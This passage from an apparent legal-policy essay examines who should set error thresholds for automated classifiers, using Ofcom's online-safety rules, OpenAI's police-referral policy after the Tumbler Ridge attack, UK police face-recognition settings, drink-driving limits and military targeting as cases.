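The European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to restrict free expression only by rules that are "prescribed by law", which means people must be able to foresee how the rules will apply. Graham Smith quotes Lord Sumption, a former UK Supreme Court judge, as saying that the law must not give so much discretion that its scope depends on the will of the people applying it. Under the *Online Safety Act*, those people work for the platforms. Smith argues that if two similar platforms can lawfully reach opposite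 results, users can't predict what will happen to their posts, and the rules fail the "prescribed by law" test before a court considers whether they are proportionate. A precise rule would pass that test even if it were harsh. Smith also doubts that a court could judge the proportionality of rules that set no acceptable level of error.

The reply starts from another passage by Lord Sumption, who wrote that the law doesn't have to answer every question in advance, as long as it lays down principles that people can apply predictably. Ofcom concluded that the interference with free expression was proportionate, given the severity of the harms, the principles meant to keep the technology accurate, and its other safeguards. Requiring the same precision of every service would also have drawbacks, because the same tool at the same threshold is much less precise on a service where illegal posts are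 rare. A figure that suited a file-sharing site might be impossible for a recipe forum to reach. Even Graham Smith accepts that Ofcom has to avoid dictating the technology while keeping its effects foreseeable, and he thinks doing both may be impossible.

The objection is stronger on proportionality than on foreseeability. If a rule let a platform wrongly flag at most 1% of lawful posts, the historian still could not predict whether the manual would be flagged without knowing which kinds of lawful post the program mistakes for illegal ones. But a court could use a cap or published error rates to compare the lawful posts lost with the illegal ones caught.

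Ofcom finalised its rules on 16 November 2026, to take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ofcom dropped its plan for automatic fraud detection because it had a high degree of confidence only in tools for detecting images of child sexual abuse. Large platforms must look for such images, including ones nobody has identified before, but only in content that users share publicly. The narrower scope partly weakens the objection, because judging whether a post is fraudulent often depends on facts outside it, such as whether the seller ever sends the goods, while identifying an image of child abuse usually takes much less context.

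Context matters more in two other parts of the final rules. Platforms may judge a whole encrypted group by its profile picture, its description, or coded terms that a British police report supports. Some members may have shared nothing illegal, like the tavern customers whom police searched in *Ybarra v. Illinois*, although people do choose to join a group. Ofcom acknowledged that judging groups this way "may interfere significantly with users' privacy". Platforms must also keep suspected terrorist, hate, suicide and self-harm content out of children's recommendation feeds. When in doubt, they must leave the post out, but a mistake only makes a lawful post harder for children to find, so a low threshold is easier to justify.

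### Standards of accuracy with no error rate

Ofcom has a stronger power to issue a "technology notice", which orders a particular company to use an accredited tool to look for terrorism content or content involving child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA). A terrorism notice can cover only public content, but a CSEA notice can also cover private messages. Ofcom, or someone it appoints, can accredit a tool only if it meets minimum standards of accuracy, which the Secretary of State, a government minister, approves on Ofcom's advice.

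These standards seemed likely to include a threshold. In December 2024, Ofcom consulted on whether to rely on an audit alone or to add independent performance testing. For the testing option, it listed ten measures, including the false positive rate, miss rate, precision and processing speed, and proposed calculating a benchmarked threshold for each.

Ofcom also had to decide what mix of content to test on. Most services contain very little terrorism or CSEA content, so a realistic test set would too. But testers need many illegal examples to measure how many a tool misses, and Ofcom considered including more than a service would normally have. Suppose a tool catches 99% of illegal images and wrongly flags 1% of lawful ones. If half of the test images are illegal, 99% of its flags are correct, but on a service where one image in 10,000 is illegal, only about 1% are. A minimum precision measured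 on the test set would therefore be a poor guide to how often the tool's flags are correct on a real service. The false positive rate carries over better, but it depends on which lawful images the testers choose. Ofcom wanted extra "near-neighbours", such as legal pornography in a test for CSEA, which would probably make the rate look worse than it is in ordinary use.

On 8 May 2026 Ofcom advised the minister to rely on an audit. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom rejected mandatory independent testing. The draft standards in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) group 16 objectives under four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. Developers answer questions about each objective. An assessor gives 5 points for robust and comprehensive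 evidence, 1 point for evidence with notable limitations, and nothing for missing or misleading evidence. The points for each objective and principle are then converted into a score out of 100.

| What the assessor scores | Minimum score |
|---|---|
| Evidence about the tool's measured performance | 80 |
| Each of the other 15 objectives | 40 |
| Each of the four principles | 60 |
| Overall, with maintainability counting for 10% and the others for 30% each | 60 |

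None of the numbers in the draft limits errors. A score of 80 means that the developer has documented the tool's performance well, not that the tool is right 80% of the time. If the performance objective had four questions, a developer could reach 80 with three answers worth 5 points and one worth 1.

The draft defines the false positive rate and requires developers to measure it, but sets no maximum. On a service that receives 10 million lawful images a day, a tool that wrongly flags 2% of them would flag 200,000, while one that wrongly flags 0.01% would flag 1,000. The first tool could get full marks if its developer documented the tests thoroughly, even if the second failed because of poor paperwork. The results must also show that the tool suits its intended setting, so an assessor could reject the first tool as unsuitable, but would have to decide how many false positives were too many.

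The NCA had recommended test sets with a stated ratio of lawful to illegal content, and suggested that using the same data for every tool would build trust. Ofcom replied that even if it required particular data, it could not easily tell whether developers had tested honestly or had processed the data to improve their results. This is a good reason not to rely on developers' own tests, but the audit does rely on them. Independent testing would have addressed this better.

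Some developers build their tools without access to the training data, or to the inputs and outputs. If they can explain why they have no evidence for an objective about bias, data processing or secondary checks, the assessor may leave that objective out of the score. A tool could then pass the fairness principle based only on the remaining objective, which concerns whether people can understand its decisions.

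Several groups wanted Ofcom to assess a tool's effect on human rights before accrediting it. Ofcom prefers to do so when it considers a notice, because only then will it know which service would use the tool. It must then decide whether the notice is necessary and proportionate, and may test the tool's compatibility with that service. This postpones the choice about errors until Ofcom is considering one company, where the base rate will be easier to estimate.

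The British government published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* on 4 September 2026, following Ofcom's advice. If the published text keeps the draft's scoring, the standards set no maximum error rate. They came into force that month, but by mid-November Ofcom had not announced an accredited tool, according to Martin.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge attack

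In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account. Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, an 18-year-old, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five pupils at a school, and then died by suicide.

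Two weeks later, OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to a Canadian minister. According to O'Leary (2026), the company had not found "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. Credibility concerns how likely an attack is, and imminence concerns how soon it will happen. The attack came about eight months after OpenAI closed the account. Even a reviewer who foresaw it might have concluded in June that it was not imminent, but police could have used those months to investigate. An imminence requirement makes more sense for an emergency call than for a referral that leads to an inquiry.

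Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting, gives another account. The province alleges that members of OpenAI's safety team recommended contacting the police, but that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them. The claim relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. If it is true, the standard allowed people at the same company to reach opposite conclusions from the same conversations.

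By the time of the letter, OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible. It no longer expects a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT, since someone may pose an imminent risk without discussing all three. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the automated system's thresholds. Closing the attacker's first account had not stopped the attacker from using ChatGPT or kept them under observation, because they had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after police released their name.

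O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would have referred the account it closed in June 2025. This is weak evidence that the criteria are better, because any company can loosen a rule until it catches a case the company already knows about. Judging the criteria would also require knowing how many other accounts they would have referred and how many of those users were dangerous, and the letter doesn't give those figures.

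### What a lower threshold would do

The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, and 500 of them will carry out a serious attack within a year. The company considers three referral rules.

| Referral rule | Future attackers reported | Other users reported | Share of reported users who will attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 5,000 | 2% |
| Looser | 250 | 25,000 | 1% |
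| Loosest | 400 | 250,000 | 0.16% |

Even under the loosest rule, 99.95% of the users who will never attack anyone go unreported. But because attackers are so rare, nearly everyone reported is harmless. Moving from the strict rule to the looser one adds about 133 false reports for each additional attacker caught, and moving from there to the loosest adds 1,500.

A rule may be justified even if few of its reports are correct, because a false report usually does far less harm than a killing. Many people would accept 133 false reports to identify one more attacker. But police won't always prevent an attack that has been reported. If they prevented one in five, the looser rule would produce about 667 extra false reports for each additional attack prevented, and the loosest rule would produce 7,500.

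The harm of a false report depends on what police do with it. A 1% chance of a future attack would presumably not justify a search, but it might justify checking whether the person owns a gun. An armed visit to someone in a mental health crisis could end in a death. Fear of a police visit might also stop people from confiding in the chatbot, an example of the chilling effect that Kaplow described. OpenAI said in court that ChatGPT had recommended professional help to the attacker more than 500 times. Such advice evidently doesn't always work, but people who stop confiding in the chatbot may never receive it.

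### Duties to report threats

British Columbia sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco in September 2026, seeking damages and an order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence. Such an order could turn a voluntary policy into a legal duty. Thirty other plaintiffs had joined the litigation, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that the province's attorney general complained about that refusal. A judge later refused to keep the conversations entirely sealed and allowed only narrow redactions, so outsiders may be able to compare what the reviewers saw with the threshold they applied.

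On 7 December 2026 OpenAI asked the federal courts to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI argues it had no legal duty to alert the police and lacks the "special duty to warn" that binds psychotherapists. That duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told a university therapist that he intended to kill a young woman and later killed her. California's Supreme Court accepted that therapists would give some unnecessary warnings and called this "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that might be saved.

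The same reasoning leads to a different conclusion for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. A therapist knows the patient, sees few people who make threats, and can ask further questions. Requiring an identifiable victim also limits how many warnings are possible. A conversation about gun violence would not necessarily have identified the Tumbler Ridge school or its pupils. OpenAI's argument about the existing duty is therefore reasonable, but it doesn't show that a duty suited to chatbots would be a mistake.

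European law already sets a lower threshold. Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they learn of information raising a suspicion that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. The crime need not be imminent. It is less clear whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service.

A duty that punishes only missed attacks would push the company to set its reporting threshold too low. Suppose each missed attack costs the company $10 million in damages and each false report costs it $100 in staff time. The company would then minimize its expected costs by reporting anyone with more than about a one-in-100,000 chance of attacking. If one user in a million is a future attacker, a sign only ten times as common among attackers as among other users would be enough to trigger a report.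 This would be a sensible choice for the company, because the police and the people it wrongly reported would bear most of the resulting harm. A legislature could reduce this effect by protecting companies that follow a tested procedure from liability for the attacks they miss, and by requiring them to publish how many of their reports prove unfounded.

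## Who has the authority to set a threshold

OpenAI decided for itself when to report a user to the police, and British platforms largely decide for themselves how many lawful posts to flag. British police chiefs have had similar freedom over face recognition thresholds. In 2024 they raised one and lowered it the next month, and the public found out more than a year later.

### A threshold that rose and fell again

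British police can search the Police National Database with a photo of an unknown suspect. Cognitec software compares the photo with about 19 million custody photos and returns the most similar faces that score above a threshold. Police run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

In September 2024 the National Police Chiefs' Council learned that the facial recognition software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for photos of women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. But Wilding and Boffey, citing the council's documents, report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is about 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match each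 month. Police forces complained, and the old threshold returned the next month.

*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, gives the error rates behind this dispute. The laboratory searched about 180,000 custody photos for 401 people recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets. It measured how often the software found a person who was in the database, and how often it returned a wrong face for a person who wasn't.

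| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong face returned, all groups | White people | Asian people | Black people | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

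A wrong result harms the person whose custody photo comes up, who may become a suspect. That person usually belongs to the same group as the person in the police photo. At a threshold of 0.80, the rate of wrong results for Black women was almost 100 times the 0.1% rate for White women. The exact multiple is unreliable, because 0.1% of the roughly 800 searches for White women is a single search. The gap between White people and the other two groups is much too large to be due to chance.

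The Home Office refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police use, but it said in its summary that at the operational setting the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where at least one in ten searches for a Black woman who is not in the database returns somebody else.

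A threshold of 0.90 removes the false matches but creates a gap in correct matches. The software then finds 98% of Asian people who are in the database, 91% of White people and 87% of Black people. The rate for Black men is 83%.

The police chiefs' reversal was reasonable only if many of the lost leads were correct. Suppose the raised threshold was 0.90 and police photos were as clear as the laboratory's. The software would have found the right person in 92% of searches for people in the database and returned nobody else, so a 14% return rate would mean that about 15 of every 100 searches were for people in the database. At the old setting, 56 of every 100 searches returned somebody, so about 41 would have returned only the wrong people. But security-camera photos are usually worse than the laboratory's, and a blurred photo of the right person scores lower, so many of the lost leads could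 have been correct. The documents that Wilding and Boffey describe include the number of leads lost but not how many were correct.

The Home Office relies on human review, in which a trained operator and then an investigating officer examine every possible match. Police must also look for other evidence before acting. Reviewers can still miss false matches, as the study described earlier found. The council's documents recorded no wrongful arrests, but nobody knows how many people police questioned by mistake. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, said the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design". The Home Office has bought a replacement that it says has no significant bias, and forces can start using it in 2027.

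### Live cameras and the High Court

Live face recognition cameras scan people in the street and compare them with a watchlist. London's Metropolitan Police uses NeoFace, a program from the Japanese company NEC. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), a laboratory study of NeoFace, found no statistically significant difference between groups at a threshold of 0.60, Computer Weekly reports. At 0.58 and 0.56, false matches became more common and a significant racial imbalance appeared, according to Biometric Update.

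According to ID Tech Wire, the Met used NEC's default setting of 0.60. Immigration Enforcement, a branch of the Home Office, requires a threshold above 0.64 for its own cameras. It cites the same tests and notes in its procedure that South Wales Police was using 0.64.

A finding of no significant difference is weaker than it sounds, because only about 400 people took part in the laboratory's study and there is little to compare when a threshold produces very few false matches. In the Cognitec test at 0.85, the rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for White women, yet the laboratory considered the differences too small to assess. Results from the street are more worrying. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the Met's cameras led to 962 arrests and falsely flagged ten people, eight of them Black, between September 2024 and September 2025. Even if 40%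 of the people scanned were Black, the probability of eight or more of the ten being Black by chance would be only about 1 in 80. The watchlists may explain part of the imbalance, since a list with many Black people on it creates more chances of a false match with a Black passer-by.

The best-known false match happened before that period, on 23 February 2024, when the Met's cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers doubted he was the man they wanted but still questioned him, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. No practical threshold prevents every mistake of this kind. In the Cognitec test, photos of identical twins scored as high as two photos of the same person.

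Thompson and Silkie Carlo, who directs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, took the Met to court. They argued that its policy gave officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where, so its interference with their rights was not "in accordance with the law". The High Court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. According to the court's *Press Summary* (2026), the policy restricts cameras to three uses, including at crime hotspots, and sets detailed rules for watchlists and locations.

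The ruling in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026) doesn't show that 0.60 was lawful or a good choice. As Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues point out, the claimants did not challenge the proportionality of the policy, and nobody disputed the laboratory's methods or conclusions. The judges, Holgate and Farbey, described the threshold as a score "indicating the required likelihood of a positive match", although a similarity score is not a likelihood. They also wrote that courts are not responsible for policy choices about policing. Thompson intends to appeal, according to the legal blog Inforrm, and Big Brother Watch has been raising money for the appeal.

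The government is preparing new legislation. In December 2025 the Home Office proposed an oversight body that could set standards, investigate misuse and enforce the rules. The outcome, which the Home Office announced on 4 November in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), gives the new watchdog a smaller role in setting standards. It will "advise on standards", and ministers will consult it when they write a legally binding code. It will be able to ask a court to stop a force that breaks the rules. Police software will also need independent testing for bias.

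The announcement does not say who will choose thresholds. Two weeks later, William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, raised a similar question in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), asking who would determine whether each use of the technology works and is acceptable. The answer may come in the Police Reform Bill, which he had not yet seen.

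### Limits that lawmakers already set

Legislatures and government departments have written numerical cutoffs into law for decades. In 1967 Britain set a drink-driving limit of 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, which Scotland lowered to 50 in 2014. Driving over the limit is an offence in itself, so the court doesn't have to decide whether the alcohol affected the person's driving.

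The court still has to be sure that the driver was over the limit, and laboratory measurements vary slightly, so British forensic laboratories subtract 6 milligrams from readings up to 100 and 6% from higher ones. Under a limit of 80, a driver with a reading of 86 is not guilty. If measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 milligrams, a laboratory will wrongly report a driver whose true level is exactly 80 about once in 740 tests. It will also miss about five in six drivers whose true level is 84.

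Parliament set the drink-driving limit at 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood. Scientists chose how much to deduct from each reading to allow for measurement error, and this deduction serves the same purpose as "beyond reasonable doubt". Only the deduction carries over to most classifiers, because a legislature can't sensibly define a fighter as someone a classifier scores above 80.

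The US government's drug tests for its employees are closer to a classifier, because a reading is only evidence of drug use. Under a 1987 law, the Department of Health and Human Services sets the cutoffs. For marijuana, a cheap first test of the employee's urine must show at least 50 nanograms per millilitre, and a more precise test must then find at least 15 nanograms per millilitre of a particular chemical. A doctor reviews each positive result and asks the employee about innocent explanations.

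In 1998 the department raised the first cutoff for opiates from 300 nanograms to 2,000, because poppy seeds and legal medicines had caused many positive results. The higher cutoff also let more heroin users pass. British police chiefs faced a similar choice in 2024, but the American department had published its proposal with reasons and invited comments before deciding.

### Officials who chose a cost ratio

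Officials in Philadelphia chose how to weigh missed cases against false alarms and left the threshold to statisticians. Richard Berk, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, worked with colleagues on a program for the city's probation department that predicted which people under supervision would be charged with murder or attempted murder within two years. The department decided that missing one such person was as bad as wrongly flagging ten others.

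Under the cost formula, this ratio gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 9%. Blackstone's ratio, which is the reverse, gives 91%. The low threshold is easier to defend because the department wanted the forecasts to guide how closely officers supervised people, and close supervision does less harm than prison. But the people on probation had no part in choosing the ratio and might have chosen a different one. In the study of restraints in psychiatric hospitals, patients and doctors disagreed even about which mistake was worse.

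Berk's team also did not apply a 9% cutoff, but adjusted the program until it made about ten false positives for each person it missed in the test data. DeKay showed for criminal trials that the ratio of errors is not the same as the ratio of their harms. Suppose that 300 of 30,000 people will be charged, and that the program flags 150 of them along with 1,500 others. It then makes exactly ten false positives for each person it misses. About 9% of the people flagged will be charged, but those just above the cutoff are less likely to be charged than that average. The program therefore treats a missed killer as more than ten times as bad as a false positive, which is not what the officials asked for.

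Asking officials for a cost ratio is still a good idea, because they can judge how bad a mistake is without knowing how the program works. The engineers should then show them the probability of a charge among people near the cutoff, so the officials can check whether they would want to supervise those people more closely.

### Developers and the forces that buy from them

Developers know the software best and can test it on more cases than most customers can. NEC's default of 0.60 was the setting at which the laboratory found no significant racial difference. But developers don't know how rare wanted people will be on a particular street or what officers will do after a match. They also earn money when customers find the product useful, and customers notice missing leads more easily than wrong ones.

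Customers can also ignore a developer's advice. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's face recognition service, at its default threshold of 80%, to compare photos of members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos, and got 28 false matches. Amazon replied that it advised police to use at least 95%, and later recommended 99%. In 2019 a sheriff's office in Oregon that used the service told the news site Gizmodo that it didn't set a threshold at all.

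Operators know what a match leads to, which is the best argument for letting them choose the threshold. A police force that has staff to check every result can accept more false matches than one that sends officers straight to a suspect's door. Police also know whether they are looking for a murderer or a shoplifter. The weakness is that operators feel one kind of error much more than the other. In 2024, police forces could count the leads they had lost, while people wrongly listed under the old threshold didn't know and could not complain. OpenAI had the same problem when it set its referral threshold, since the possible victims were not its customers.

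In *Procurement as Policy* (2019), Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argue that government agencies often make policy when they buy machine-learning software. When an agency writes a rule about whom to investigate, American administrative law usually requires it to explain its reasons, and often to consult the public first. But when it buys software that makes the same choice, it may follow only purchasing rules, which concern price and fair competition. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to identify the value judgements built into a system and justify them as they would any other policy.

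A threshold determines whom the government treats as a suspect, and a small change can affect thousands of people, so the case for public consultation is stronger than for most purchases. Officials could object that almost every purchase involves value judgements. Faster police cars change the risk to pedestrians, for example, and nobody expects a public consultation about engines. They could add that an agency would never finish if it had to consult on every software setting. But the drug-testing rules show that an agency can consult on a cutoff without halting the programme.

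The EU's AI Act gives buyers more information. Its rules for high-risk systems, which do not apply yet, cover many police uses of face recognition. A system must have "an appropriate level of accuracy", and its instructions must state that level and the measures used. Where appropriate, they must also describe how well the system works for the groups it is meant for. Developers must test against measures and probability thresholds that they set in advance, but the act sets no maximum error rate. If Cognitec sold its software under these rules, police would receive something like the laboratory's table and would still have to choose a threshold from it.

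The act also requires two competent people to confirm a face match separately before anyone acts on it, although a country can waive this for its police if it considers the rule disproportionate. Somebody still has to set the match threshold, which affects how many wrong faces the two people see.

### Agencies, regulators, courts and legislatures

A government department can combine expertise with public accountability, as the Department of Health and Human Services did with drug tests. It can revise a threshold when the evidence changes, and ministers answer for its decisions. The danger is that the department also wants the programme to succeed. The Home Office bought the Cognitec software, promotes police use of face recognition, and is now responsible for the code that will govern that use. It says that tests of the replacement software will inform its operational settings, but it will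 both interpret the results and choose the settings.

Gikay (2026), a legal scholar at Brunel University, recommended to the Home Office an independent regulator that would set and enforce standards. Such a body has no cases to solve, so it loses nothing when a higher threshold produces fewer leads, which is probably the strongest reason for having one. Oswald and colleagues also want a regulator with the power to intervene, partly because nobody outside the police checks whether a threshold still suits the conditions in which the police use it. Police delete each watchlist after an operation, so outsiders can't work out whom the cameras missed.

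A regulator may avoid choosing a number for fear of blame. Ofcom's draft standards for content-detection tools, for example, contain no maximum error rate. A watchdog that only gives advice could avoid choosing one even more easily.

Courts hear from people harmed by mistakes, and they don't depend on the police for their budget or promotion. They can also set a numerical threshold when they have to. German criminal law punishes people who drive while unfit because of alcohol, but it doesn't say how much alcohol makes a driver unfit. In 1990 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that any driver with at least 1.1 grams of alcohol per kilogram of blood is unfit. It took 1.0 from scientific evidence about driving and added 0.1 for measurement error. The court had used 1.3 since 1966, and it lowered the threshold partly because laboratories had improved and needed a smaller margin.

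This is a rare case of judges turning a verbal standard into a threshold with a safety margin. It worked because the same question came up in thousands of trials and alcohol is the same substance in every laboratory. Judges who review police software usually see one case, and they can decide only what the two sides argue. Thompson's case gave the High Court an example of a false match, but nobody asked it to decide whether a threshold of 0.60 was too low. Courts are better at requiring clear rules than at writing them. In 2020, for example, the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police because its policy was too vague about who could be on a watchlist and where police could put the cameras.

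A legislature has the best claim to decide how many innocent people the police may inconvenience to catch one offender, because voters can remove its members. JUSTICE, a British law reform charity, wants police to use these technologies only when they meet conditions set by statute. But legislatures work slowly, and a score written into an act would soon be meaningless. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser describes tests of another live system at thresholds of 63, 55 and 50, on a different scale from NEC's. A new version of the same program may also give the same pair of photos a different score. Politicians may also dislike putting an acceptable number of mistakes in writing because, as Starkie argued in 1824, they would seem to consent to each one.

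The legislature can set a maximum error rate and leave the technical work to a regulator. Suppose Parliament required that no more than 1% of searches for people outside the database return a wrong face, in every racial group and for both sexes. In the laboratory's results, the error rate for Black women at 0.85 exceeds that limit, so police would have to use a setting closer to 0.90. At 0.90 they would find 5.5 fewer of every 100 people who are in the database. Members of Parliament could debate that trade-off without understanding the software. The regulator would work out the score that meets the limit for each new version, and police forces could choose a stricter setting but not a looser one.

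The main difficulty with a legal maximum error rate is choosing the test. The law would have to specify the size of the database and the quality of the photos, or police could meet the limit by testing the software on easy searches. A larger database gives the software more chances to find a wrong face that looks similar, and the national database has about 100 times as many photos as the laboratory's. If every comparison were independent, a 2.7% error rate with 180,000 photos would become about 94% with 19 million. The real increase must be smaller, because only 56% of police searches returned anyone at the old setting.

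### Commanders, headquarters and states

In war, the commander, higher command or the state sets the threshold. The EU AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, and no independent regulator inspects an army's thresholds during a campaign.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places the duty to verify targets on those who plan or decide on an attack, which is a good reason to let them judge how sure they need to be. Commanders also know how urgent an attack is and whether the army can keep watching the suspected target. But they cannot test a classifier on people whose status is already known. The need for targets can also push the threshold down, as reportedly happened with Israel's Lavender system.

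A higher headquarters can measure error rates across many operations and set a different threshold for each town, which is necessary when fighters are much rarer in some towns than in others. It already uses rules of engagement to limit what commanders may do. However, headquarters itself may be demanding more targets. A fixed number can also start to look like permission. If headquarters requires a score of 90, an officer may stop asking questions about a man who scores 91. Dorsey fears that the American cutoff for expected civilian deaths came to look like permission too.

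The state can choose a number in peacetime, when there is no pressure to add targets. It is also responsible to other countries for what its soldiers do. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether a new weapon would break the law, and this review could include the program's threshold, although it is uncertain whether the article covers software that only recommends targets. But states have often preferred to keep the law vague, as they did with the doubt rules.

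A state could set a minimum probability for anyone on a target list prepared in advance. Headquarters would convert it into a threshold score for each program and place, and the commander could demand more certainty but not less. This would remove the flexibility that Schmitt and Schauss want for very valuable targets. But the minimum need not bind a soldier who has seconds to react to gunfire, since that soldier isn't choosing names from a list.

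### Whether to publish the number

People sometimes exploit thresholds they know about. Under British police guidance, officers usually take no action against a driver in a 30 mph zone until the speed reaches 35 mph, so drivers who know this can travel at 34 with little risk of a penalty. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and some customers split their deposits into smaller amounts to avoid the report, which Congress made a crime in 1986. US law lets the tax authorities keep secret the scoring rules they use to choose whom to audit.

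A government can't keep a limit secret when the limit defines an offence, because people can't obey a rule they don't know. The drink-driving limit has to be public even if some drivers treat it as an allowance. The case for secrecy is stronger when officials use a number only to choose whom to examine more closely. A tax cheat who knew the scoring rules could claim slightly less than the amount that triggers an audit.

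The danger of publishing a threshold depends on whether people can control their scores. A depositor can pay in $9,900 to stay under a $10,000 reporting threshold. Immigration Enforcement has published its minimum face-match score of 0.64, but it is hard to see how anyone could use the figure to escape, because nobody can adjust their face to score 0.63. A wanted man can cover his face or avoid the cameras without knowing the threshold. Online platforms are more vulnerable because a spammer can change a post slightly and try again until it gets through. But the spammer doesn't need to know the threshold either, so secrecy doesn't protect the platform much.

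An army has much more reason to keep the program's features secret than its threshold. Fighters who learned that the program looks for frequent changes of phone would stop changing phones. If they learned that the army requires a 90% probability, they would know only that it is cautious. They might then hide among civilians more often, but the rule that protects people whose status is in doubt is already public and carries the same risk. A state could therefore publish its minimum probability and tested error rates while keeping the features and scores secret.

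Error rates are also more useful to the public than the threshold alone, because people can't interpret a threshold of 0.80 without seeing the test results. For the Police National Database, the public has the test results but doesn't know the threshold. The software returns a wrong face for about 10% of Black women who aren't in the database if it is set at 0.80, and for 72% if it is set at 0.70.
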